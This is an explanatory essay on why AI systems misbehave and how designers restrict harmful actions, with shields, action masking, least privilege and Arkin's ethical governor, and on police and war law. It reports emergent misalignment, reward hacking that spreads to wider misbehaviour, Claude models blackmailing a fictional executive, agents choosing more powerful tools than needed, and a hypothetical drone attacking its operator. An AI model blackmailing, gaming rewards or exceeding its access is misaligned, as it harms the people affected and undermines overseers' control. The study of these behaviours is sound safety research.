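In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model's answers to unrelated questions then began to express a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. None of this was in the new training data. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code with an educational purpose caused it.

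The educational version suggests that flawed code isn't enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have inferred what kind of assistant would secretly write such code, then behaved like that assistant in other situations. The narrow training didn't link bad code to murder, so the model probably learned that link from its pretraining text.

Training can overwrite what a model learned from pretraining as well as what it learned later. Removing the restraint with a little more training therefore doesn't show that post-training supplied it.

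Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide a better comparison in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights on insecure code, and used versions trained on secure code as controls. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

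This test is fairer to base models than a wargame because completing sentences doesn't require following instructions. On a ten-point alignment scale, training on insecure code lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3.1's completions by an average of 3.7 points relative to training on secure code. It lowered the base version's score by 1.8 points, although the drop was statistically significant in only one of two runs. If post-training had supplied all the restraint, the base version should have had little to lose. The base version may have had some restraint from its data, or the insecure code may have added something harmful that wasn't there before.

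Post-training probably accounts for some of the larger drop. The models that started out best aligned tended to lose the most, as we would expect if narrow training weakens earlier safety training. But Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may instead be more sensitive to any further training. Qwen3-30B also doesn't fit the pattern, since its base version showed the effect in one run and its post-trained version never did.

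According to Schreiber and Goldstein, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* found that the internal activity of misaligned models points in nearly the same direction as that of base models, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. This supports the idea that narrow training partly returns a model to its state before post-training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a test question could predict how badly aligned its answer would be after narrow training. So pretraining seems to affect which questions get misaligned answers, even if later training causes the misalignment.

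Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports suggested. It occurred consistently in GPT-4o but in only two of the 12 other models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they picked for their interesting results, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The models had also learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the wider misalignment appeared, so developers can often prevent it by stopping training early.

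Stopping training early works less well when the task itself involves hurting people. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and this caused misalignment in all 12, usually before the model had learned half of the task.

Better pretraining data doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about well-behaved AI and then on insecure examples, the models still became misaligned.

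### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many could reward cheating by accident. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training then misbehaved more widely.

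A model may learn to cheat from very few examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gives models arithmetic puzzles that they can either solve or pass by altering the program that checks the answer. Models first trained on another model's worked examples learned to cheat even when only 1 percent of those examples involved cheating. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. In this case, both the examples and the later rewards contributed to the behaviour.

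One defence, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to an unusual request rather than as part of its own character, as it could with the educational code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 percent, but that certain prompts could still bring the behaviour back. Training on synthetic documents doesn't seem to offer the same protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that it didn't stop misalignment from spreading after reward hacking.

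### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why its models blackmailed the fictional executive Kyle Johnson. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. Given an inbox full of secrets, the model may have continued the scene as a thriller writer would.

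In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because the other names weren't connected to the character Anthropic had trained. Kutasov and colleagues also showed that training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the harmful choices, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The argument for ruling out side effects from other training is less convincing. Its main evidence is that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. It can't show what happens when a model spends most of its training being rewarded for completing tasks, as in the MACHIAVELLI games.

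The remedies are easier to assess than the cause of the harmful behavior. Most results in the table below are averages over three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Harmful choices before | Harmful choices after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens of an AI refusing similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
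| Similar refusals with explicit ethical reasoning | 22% | 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, plus stories about well-behaved AI | 65% | 19% |

Examples that only showed the right choice were much less effective than examples that also explained it. Kutasov and colleagues found the same when they produced the advice data. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its principles more closely, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent.

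The advice data is the most interesting case because it differs so much from the tests. In the training examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. A model that had only memorised "don't blackmail executives" wouldn't have improved much on the tests from this training.

In a transcript from after this training, the model still listed blackmail among its options, along with complaining to management and accepting its replacement. But it rejected blackmail because it would violate Johnson's privacy and manipulate him, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.6 had focused mainly on the risk that the threat might backfire. One transcript is weak evidence, but it suggests that training increased the weight the model gave to harm and did little to change which options it considered.

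### Did the improvement carry over?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

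The advice data lowered misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated tests more than the much larger set of refusals did. In an experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Newer models may refrain only because they recognise the scenario, but the models in the table's experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario. Anthropic tested its own models, and other developers' models may respond differently to the same data.

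The successful methods also make the two hypotheses harder to separate. The stories and documents resemble pretraining text, but Anthropic generated them with language models and added them after pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them in the last 1 percent of base training. The content of the text seems to matter more than its timing in training.

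### Are more capable models safer?

More capable models are sometimes more restrained and sometimes less. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-4 was much less violent than the weaker GPT-3.5. In the blackmail test a year later, more capable models often behaved worse. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, blackmailed Johnson in 10 percent of runs, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 3 and nearly every run for Claude Opus 4. Some weaker models may have behaved well only because they didn't see how useful the affair could be as leverage.

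The blackmail rate then fell to zero in later Claude models, which were even more capable. Capability can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the change in training is the more likely cause. PropensityBench also supports this explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tools far more often than o3, another leading model of the time.

Larger models may also lose their restraint more easily. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the damage from insecure code tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.67) and was consistent only in models with more than about 200 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. For reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. They tested only a few very large models, so the threshold is uncertain. But a company that adapts a large, well-behaved model to a narrow job should test it again before giving it anything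 dangerous to do, because its good behaviour may not last.

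## Does taking away the harmful actions solve the problem?

Further training can remove the restraint a model learned in earlier training, so designers who don't want to depend on that restraint can make the harmful actions unavailable instead. For example, a guard robot with no gun can't shoot an intruder, however little weight it gives to the intruder's life.

Taking away harmful actions works best when designers can list them in advance and the best remaining option is mild. Otherwise, the system may cause similar damage through other actions, or do nothing while somebody gets hurt.

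### Masks and shields

Many agents choose actions by assigning each one a probability. *Masking* sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they add to 1. Suppose a half-trained guard robot has a 0.1 chance of locking the doors, 0.2 of using the stun device, 0.3 of shooting after a warning and 0.4 of shooting without one. If its designers mask both kinds of shooting, it locks the doors a third of the time and uses the stun device two thirds of the time.

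Programmers mostly use masking to stop game-playing agents from attempting illegal moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking still worked well as the number of illegal moves grew. Agents that lost points for illegal moves, rather than having them masked, sometimes struggled to earn even their first reward. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), an agent trained without a mask can also learn to avoid an action where it is valid because the action was invalid elsewhere. For example, a robot that learned not to use its stun device near water might become less likely to use it on dry land.

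The agents in the 2020 experiments still behaved usefully after the mask was removed. That is good for a game, but it doesn't show that they would avoid the forbidden actions. An agent can't learn from the results of an action it never tries, so a mask used for safety has to stay on.

A *shield* is a separate program that checks an agent's actions against a safety rule, both while the agent is learning and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent replaces the agent's choice only when that choice is unsafe.

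A shield has to look ahead and act before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, water enters at 2 litres a second, and the valve takes three seconds to close. The shield has to start closing the valve at 94 litres, because the tank would overflow if it waited until the tank was full.

When outcomes depend on chance, the shield can use a risk threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world with a slippery floor and a pool of lava, using a model of the world to calculate the risks before training begins. In a second world, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes the adversary will make the worst possible moves, so the agent can learn its task without first being caught.

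### A cap on expected harm

Designers can also limit the total harm instead of forbidding particular actions. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as follows:

choose the policy that maximises E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, E is the average over everything that might happen, and κ is the cap. Unlike a penalty in the objective, the cap does not affect the agent's score as long as the agent stays under it.

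This can have an ugly result. Let the guard robot's cost be the chance that the intruder dies, and set κ at 0.05. Using the stun device every time costs only 0.01. But the policy that best protects the bystander uses up the rest of the cap, by shooting after a warning in about 4.5 percent of cases and using the stun device in the others:

0.045 × 0.90 + 0.955 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05.

This raises the bystander's chance of living from 0.92 to about 0.921, but five times as many intruders die. The robot treats everything under the cap as available to use, though the designers meant the cap only as a limit.

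One improvement is to look at the worst outcomes as well as the average. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes *conditional value at risk*, which averages the harm over only the worst share of outcomes. In the worst 5 percent of outcomes, the policy above always kills the intruder, while using only the stun device kills him a fifth of the time. A cap of 0.2 on this measure would rule out the shooting and still allow the stun device.

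### Narrow permissions

For software agents, the usual method is the *principle of least privilege* from computer security, which is that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent freeing up space on a server might have access to the old project files but not the payroll.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says designers can apply the principle by limiting which tools the agent sees, when it may use them, which files or recipients it may use them on, how much data they return, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. *Progent* (2025) has a language model set such limits for each task based on the user's request, and revise them as results come in.

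Most agents have much broader access than this. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent can typically use all its tools at any time, even those the task doesn't need. Developers can't easily work out what access a language model needs, as they can for an ordinary program that does one job, because the model can do thousands of different jobs and they don't know which one it will be given next.

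Agents also use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. When a less powerful tool would have been enough, six of the agents still chose a more powerful one more than 30 percent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) suggests telling agents to retry a failed tool before turning to a more powerful one, or training them to use the more powerful tool only as a last resort. Both remedies try to change what the agent chooses, so they still depend on training, which a ban was supposed to avoid.

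### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the design of an *ethical governor* for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it allows the attack only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No active prohibition applies, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
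3. At least one active obligation applies, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the damage to civilians and buildings acceptable, given the target's military importance.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

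A weakness of the governor's search for a weapon is that it minimises harm across release points but not across weapons. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the release point that does the least damage, and stops if that damage is acceptable. It tries a less effective weapon only if the damage is too great. Suppose one weapon has a 0.90 chance of success and would kill one bystander, while another has a 0.89 chance and would kill nobody. If one death is acceptable for that target, the governor never evaluates the second weapon.

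When the prototype blocked an attack, the robot went back to its mission. The governor also sends a notice to the planning software, which could in principle look for a less harmful way to stop the convoy, but someone would have to build that feature.

The design makes the large assumption that a robot can eventually learn to identify targets accurately in war. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes the work as "baby-steps" and does not claim that it is ready for the field. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) examines the possibility of a person overriding the governor. If that happens, the restriction depends on the operator's judgment.

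### When permitted steps add up

A series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. A server agent might be forbidden to delete files but allowed to move them to an archive and change the archive's settings. If it sets the archive to erase anything older than a day, the files will be gone by the next morning.

The steps can also come from different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions that a company spreads across several agents can combine. For example, if one agent can read customers' records and another can email outsiders, the two together could leak the records, even though neither could do so alone.

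A good shield is a partial answer, because it assesses an action by what it can lead to. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a shield that permits an action only if the system could still stay safe forever afterwards, whatever its surroundings did. Such a shield would block the change to the archive's settings if losing the only copy of a file counted as unsafe. But it needs a model of how the archive works, and its designer must have thought to count that loss as unsafe. Meeting both requirements is realistic for a water tank but much harder for a company's whole network.

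### The nearest permitted substitute

Blocking an action doesn't remove the agent's reason for taking it. The standard illustration is a story told in 2023 by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In the story, a drone had to destroy missile sites but needed an operator's final approval. As PolitiFact recounts, Hamilton said the drone responded to refusals by attacking the operator. After the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

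None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as later saying that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that it took place, in Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave.

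The same reasoning applies to an agent that gives harm no weight. Suppose the guard robot has a fifth option, closing a heavy automatic door on the intruder, which gives the bystander a 0.94 chance of living and the intruder a 0.60 chance of dying. If w is zero and the designers forbid shooting, the robot uses the door, because the stun device gives the bystander only a 0.92 chance of living. At w = 0.05, it would use the stun device even without the ban.

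The designers could reply by forbidding the result instead of the method. A rule against any action with more than a 2 percent chance of killing would exclude both the gun and the door, if the robot predicts the risk correctly. The designers also don't need to find every dangerous option, only those that score better than the mild one. Once the gun and the door are ruled out, even the indifferent robot uses the stun device.

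A simpler fix for Hamilton's imaginary drone is to give it no points for strikes that nobody approved. It would then gain nothing by silencing the operator. It would still have a reason to deceive the operator into approving strikes, though this would probably be less deadly.

### When a ban makes things worse

If the guard robot's designers forbid all use of force, the robot locks the doors. The expected number of deaths, counting both the bystander and the intruder, is then 0.20, compared with 0.09 if it used the stun device. The ban removes the stun device, which is the least harmful option, along with the worst ones.

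*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an example in which doing nothing causes harm. A delivery robot must not push people off a bridge. It sees someone drowning, but rescuing them could mean knocking someone else into the water. A robot that follows only that constraint can continue its delivery and let the person drown.

The paper's remedy is to teach the robot duties as well as constraints, and to let an important duty such as rescue override a constraint. That seems right morally, but the constraint then no longer guarantees anything, and the paper accepts that pushing someone off the bridge would arguably not count as safe behaviour. (Arkin's governor has obligations too, but they are obligations to attack.)

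For software agents, a temporary exception to a ban on harmful actions is often enough. An agent that is never allowed to switch off a service can't stop a faulty one from overwriting a customer's data. If it can ask for permission to switch the service off, the ban only delays it until someone answers. For emergencies that leave no time to ask, the designers have to decide in advance which exceptions the agent can make on its own.

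### Actions that nobody can list

Masking harmful actions requires a complete list of the actions an agent can take, and no such list exists for an agent that can write and run code. If its designers block the delete command, it can write a program that overwrites the files with zeros. They can block that program too, but endless others have the same effect.

The better approach is to restrict what the code can access. If the operating system denies the agent write access to a folder, no program the agent writes can change the files in it, unless it exploits a flaw in the operating system. Backups also help, because they make mistakes reversible.

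But access controls can block useful actions along with harmful ones. Moving a file to cheaper storage means copying it and then removing the original, so an agent that can't remove anything can't free up any space. One solution is to give the agent a tool that copies a file, checks the copy and only then removes the original, without giving it general permission to delete. This leaves the search for less harmful alternatives to the designers, though, who have to think of archiving and build the tool for it.

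### Is an AI that follows rules safe?

The philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving an AI moral rules wouldn't necessarily make it safe. He considers rules from *deontology*, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. These theories look promising for AI safety because many of them include strong rules against harming people.

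He first considers adding absolute bans, such as "never kill people", to the AI's other values. Almost any action has some tiny chance of killing someone, so an AI that avoided every such chance could do almost nothing. If the ban applies only above some level of risk, that level is arbitrary, and the ban doesn't help the AI choose when every option exceeds it. For example, if an AI's only options are causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, a ban on both gives it no reason to choose the thousand deaths.

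A threshold also has trouble with repetition. If the AI may take any action with less than a 1 percent chance of killing someone, it can take a hundred separate actions with a 0.5 percent chance each. The chance that at least one of them kills is then

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

Designers could limit the total risk over time, and tell the AI to choose the least harmful option when every option is forbidden. But then the AI still has to compare harms. D'Alessandro accepts that a future theory might combine bans and risk properly, and claims only that there is no easy and uncontroversial way to do it now.

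His other argument starts from the view, held by many deontologists, that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Having a child creates someone who will experience both pain and pleasure. If causing the pain counts as a harm, and the pleasure doesn't vastly outweigh it, then having children is wrong. A powerful AI that accepted this reasoning might try to persuade people to stop having children. If it expected people to make it help create enormous numbers of new beings, it might even disable those people first, to keep itself from doing something worse later.

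A related *paralysis argument* concludes that an agent should do as little as possible, because almost anything it does changes who will be born and therefore who will suffer. D'Alessandro thinks another philosopher, Unruh, has answered it. Unruh holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering harm.

These dangers apply mainly to a very capable AI that follows a general moral theory whatever it implies. They don't apply to a shield that keeps a valve closed, because the shield doesn't use a moral theory. D'Alessandro thinks moral rules may be useful in more limited or specialised systems.

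### Robots with less-lethal weapons

The obvious restriction on an armed robot is a ban on lethal weapons. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police kill with remote-controlled robots carrying explosives, as a last resort when lives were at risk. It reversed the decision about a week later, after protests.

Earlier that year, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company Axon proposed putting drones armed with Tasers in schools. Axon makes the Taser, which fires two darts on wires and disables its target with an electric shock. Nine members of the company's ethics board resigned over the plan, and Axon paused it. In 2025, Florida funded a trial of similar school drones from the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel, with the aim of having them in service in 2026. These drones can fire pepper spray at an attacker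 or ram him.

People control all of these machines remotely, so the machines provide no evidence about how an AI would choose. But their use does depend on the assumption that a weapon that kills less often will lead to fewer deaths. The best evidence on that comes from police officers.

In March 2010, the Chicago police issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, who had previously had little access to them. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. The data cover 36,112 incidents, 733 of which involved firearms.

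Patrol officers used Tasers much more often, but there was no evidence that they used their guns less. At first, the number of incidents in which they used force rose by about 10 percent, though the increase was only marginally statistically significant. After the department retrained its officers in 2012, Tasers replaced some harsher methods, such as major physical force, but also some milder ones. Injuries to police fell, while injuries to civilians didn't change measurably.

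Ba and Grogger suggest this is because a Taser can be the easiest choice for an officer, even when the alternative was talking. It is quicker than persuasion and less risky for the officer than a struggle. A drone could make this worse, because the officer flying it is in no danger.

The result about guns is less certain, because officers fire them so rarely that a modest drop would be hard to detect. However, in a 2010 training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, officers facing potentially lethal resistance resorted to their firearms less often if they also had a Taser: 7 of 32 did so, compared with 17 of the 32 without one. But nobody's life was at stake in the exercise.

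More frequent use doesn't automatically cancel out the benefit. With the guard robot's invented figures, replacing one shooting with a stun prevents 0.89 deaths on average, and each unnecessary stun causes 0.01, so 89 unnecessary stuns would cancel out one avoided shooting. If the device doesn't replace any shootings, however, every unnecessary stun adds to the expected deaths.

Tasers sometimes kill. Ba and Grogger cite more than 200 deaths after Taser shocks and, from a later source, more than two million uses. The shock may not have caused every one of those deaths, and the risk is probably small for most people.

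Other weapons labelled non-lethal can be far more dangerous. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas related to the painkiller fentanyl to knock everyone out before they stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them because of the gas. Everyone inside breathed it, whatever their age or health, and too little medical help was ready when rescuers carried them out. The soldiers also shot militants who were already unconscious.

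The gas may still have been better than an assault without it, since the militants had explosives and were threatening to use them. But a robot limited to weapons its designers had classed as non-lethal might have been allowed to use this gas and given no instruction to have doctors waiting outside.

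## How do necessity and proportionality apply to AI systems?

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), adopted twelve years before the Moscow theatre siege, require police officers who use force to get medical help to anyone they injure at the earliest possible moment. They also include rules on gentler methods, equipment and training. Although written for human officers, they are a good starting point for working out what an armed machine would have to do.

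### Police rules

The principles are guidance for governments, not a treaty. Officers must, as far as possible, try non-violent means first, and they may use force only if other means are ineffective or have no prospect of working. They may fire at a person only in a few situations, mainly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may intentionally kill with a firearm only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must give a clear warning before firing, unless doing so would endanger someone or be pointless.

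Read literally, the "no promise" test is stricter than weighed necessity. Lazar rejected such a rule because the gentlest method might have very little chance of working. But an officer who tries that method first can still try another if it fails.

The guard robot's options can work the same way. It could lock the doors first, then use the stun device if the intruder gets through. Suppose the robot notices in time in a fraction f of the cases where the doors fail, and the stun device still works as well as before. The bystander's chance of living is then

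0.80 + 0.20 × f × 0.92.

This is higher than the 0.92 she gets from the stun device alone if f is above about 0.65. At f = 0.75, her chance is about 0.94, and the intruder's chance of dying falls from 0.01 to 0.0015, so both are better off. At f = 0.5, her chance is about 0.89, and the robot would do better to use the stun device immediately. Trying the gentle option first is a good rule when failure leaves enough time to try the next one.

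Under other principles, which apply long before any confrontation, governments should give officers a broad range of equipment, including non-lethal weapons, as well as shields and bullet-proof vests so that they need weapons less often. Training should cover persuasion, negotiation and crowd behaviour. Governments should also evaluate non-lethal weapons carefully and control their use, which seems wise given how readily Chicago's officers used their Tasers. A police force that bought a robot with a gun and no stun device would be ignoring the advice to provide a range of equipment.

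The principles cover officials with police powers. A private company's guard robot would instead come under ordinary self-defence and criminal law, which varies between countries.

### The Gibraltar shootings

In March 1988, British special forces shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar. According to Rights and Security International's *McCann and Others v UK*, the authorities expected an attack on a military parade and believed that the suspects' parked car contained a bomb. The soldiers believed the suspects could detonate it by remote control. But the three were unarmed and had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

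The case reached the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, state agents may kill only when it is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from unlawful violence. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the court held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated that article.

The majority blamed the operation as a whole, not the soldiers for shooting, because it accepted that they honestly believed, from what their superiors had told them, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The soldiers, once they opened fire, shot to kill automatically. PastPaperHero's *McCann and Others v United Kingdom*,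 a case note for law students, draws the general lesson that a court must examine the planning and control of an operation, including whether anyone considered less lethal alternatives.

A robot could be in the same position as the soldiers. Suppose its software receives "the suspect has a detonator" as a fact when the intelligence is only a guess. Shooting may be the best choice given that information, and a review of just the two seconds before the shot would find nothing wrong. But the people who planned the operation presented the guess as a fact, and they had a less harmful alternative hours earlier.

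Nine judges disagreed, and in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues (1995) argued that there had been no violation. They warned against judging the operation with hindsight, and pointed out that the authorities might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects after an arrest at the border. If released, the three could have tried again. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined such cases before the court did, had also found no violation, by eleven votes to six. Across the two bodies, 16 people thought the killings violated Article 2 and 20 thought they didn't. Reviewers can check a plan for missed alternatives, but reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

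### Rules for war

Armies have more freedom to kill than police do. The main limits on that freedom are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This is close to what McMahan calls wide proportionality, except that the harm is weighed against military advantage instead of lives saved.

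Article 57 adds two necessity rules. Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the people who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. Under Article 57(3), when several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. For example, an army that wants to cut a railway line should bomb a bridge in open country rather than a station in a town if either attack would stop the trains for about as long.

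The difficulty is deciding what counts as "about as long." If bombing the station would stop the trains for ten days and bombing the bridge would stop them for eight, the treaty doesn't settle whether those advantages are similar. A programmer who had to turn Article 57(3) into code would have to choose a cutoff, because the governments that wrote it didn't set one. Lazar's objection to cutoffs for similarity applies here too.

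Arkin's ethical governor stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it may satisfy the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) without ever evaluating another weapon that would work nearly as well and hurt fewer people. This seems to violate the separate rule requiring feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, since a computer could repeat the calculation for other weapons in almost no time.

AI could also help commanders choose targets. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. A longer list gives a commander more chances to find a target with few civilians nearby, but attacking more of the list will do more harm. A longer list reduces harm only if the system also estimates the danger to civilians at each target and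 the commander attacks the safer targets instead of the others.

### Killing or capturing enemy soldiers

All of these rules protect civilians. On the traditional view, a soldier may legally kill an enemy combatant at any time, even one who is asleep or retreating, unless the enemy has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. This holds even if a less harmful method would have stopped him.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, challenged this in 2009 in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. It argued that force against a lawful target must still not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. In one of its examples, an unarmed civilian in a restaurant is passing targeting information to an enemy air force by phone. He has lost his protection from attack, but if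 the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra risk.

W. Hays Parks, a retired US Marine and Pentagon lawyer, called the ICRC's guidance "legally incorrect" in the title of a 2010 article. He thought the ICRC was applying police standards that governments had never accepted for war, and that soldiers who had to consider capture first might hesitate and die. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, argued in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013) that the law does forbid killing a combatant when it is plainly unnecessary. He based this partly on the drafting history of the treaties of the 1970s.

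Goodman and the ICRC hold that military necessity still limits the force that the specific rules would otherwise allow. Parks disagrees, arguing that governments already took necessity into account when they wrote those rules, so a soldier may do whatever the rules don't prohibit.

The proposed duty doesn't require soldiers to accept additional risk, so in effect it is strict necessity. It wouldn't apply in most battles, where trying to capture an armed enemy is dangerous.

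That could change if the attacker is a robot. No soldier dies if the robot delays, so Parks's practical objection is much weaker, and the condition that capture add no risk to the attackers would be met much more often. The legal dispute, which now matters in a few unusual cases, could then affect a large share of attacks.

However, the robot would also need some way of taking a prisoner, which a flying bomb doesn't have. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, that is 18 seconds. By then the only alternative to hitting the target is to break off the attack, so anyone considering capture would have to do so before the launch.

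### A robot that doesn't need to protect itself

Arkin thinks armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, first because a robot doesn't have to survive. A soldier who isn't sure whether the figure in a doorway is a fighter may shoot because waiting could get him killed, whereas a robot can wait, and if the figure turns out to be a fighter, the army loses a machine. Arkin describes this as replacing "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first do no harm".

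He was writing about holding fire, but the argument also applies to using less force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human guard has to get closer to use a stun device than to use a gun, which raises his risk of death by 0.10. With a harm weight of 0.1, the stun device scores 0.919 and shooting after a warning scores 0.86. If the guard counts his own life as much as the bystander's, the extra risk lowers the stun device's score to 0.819, so he shoots. A robot with the same concern for the intruder but none for itself uses the stun device.

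Arkin's other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, could combine information faster than a person can, and needn't feel anger or fear. They could also avoid *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. He says this probably happened in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

Current AI systems give some reason to doubt the last two. Deadlines in Payne's wargames made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons, though it presumably felt no fear. In PropensityBench, o4-mini often disregarded an accurate warning when a forbidden tool had a harmless name, which is similar to ignoring inconvenient information. But Arkin claims only that engineers *can* design robots without these failings.

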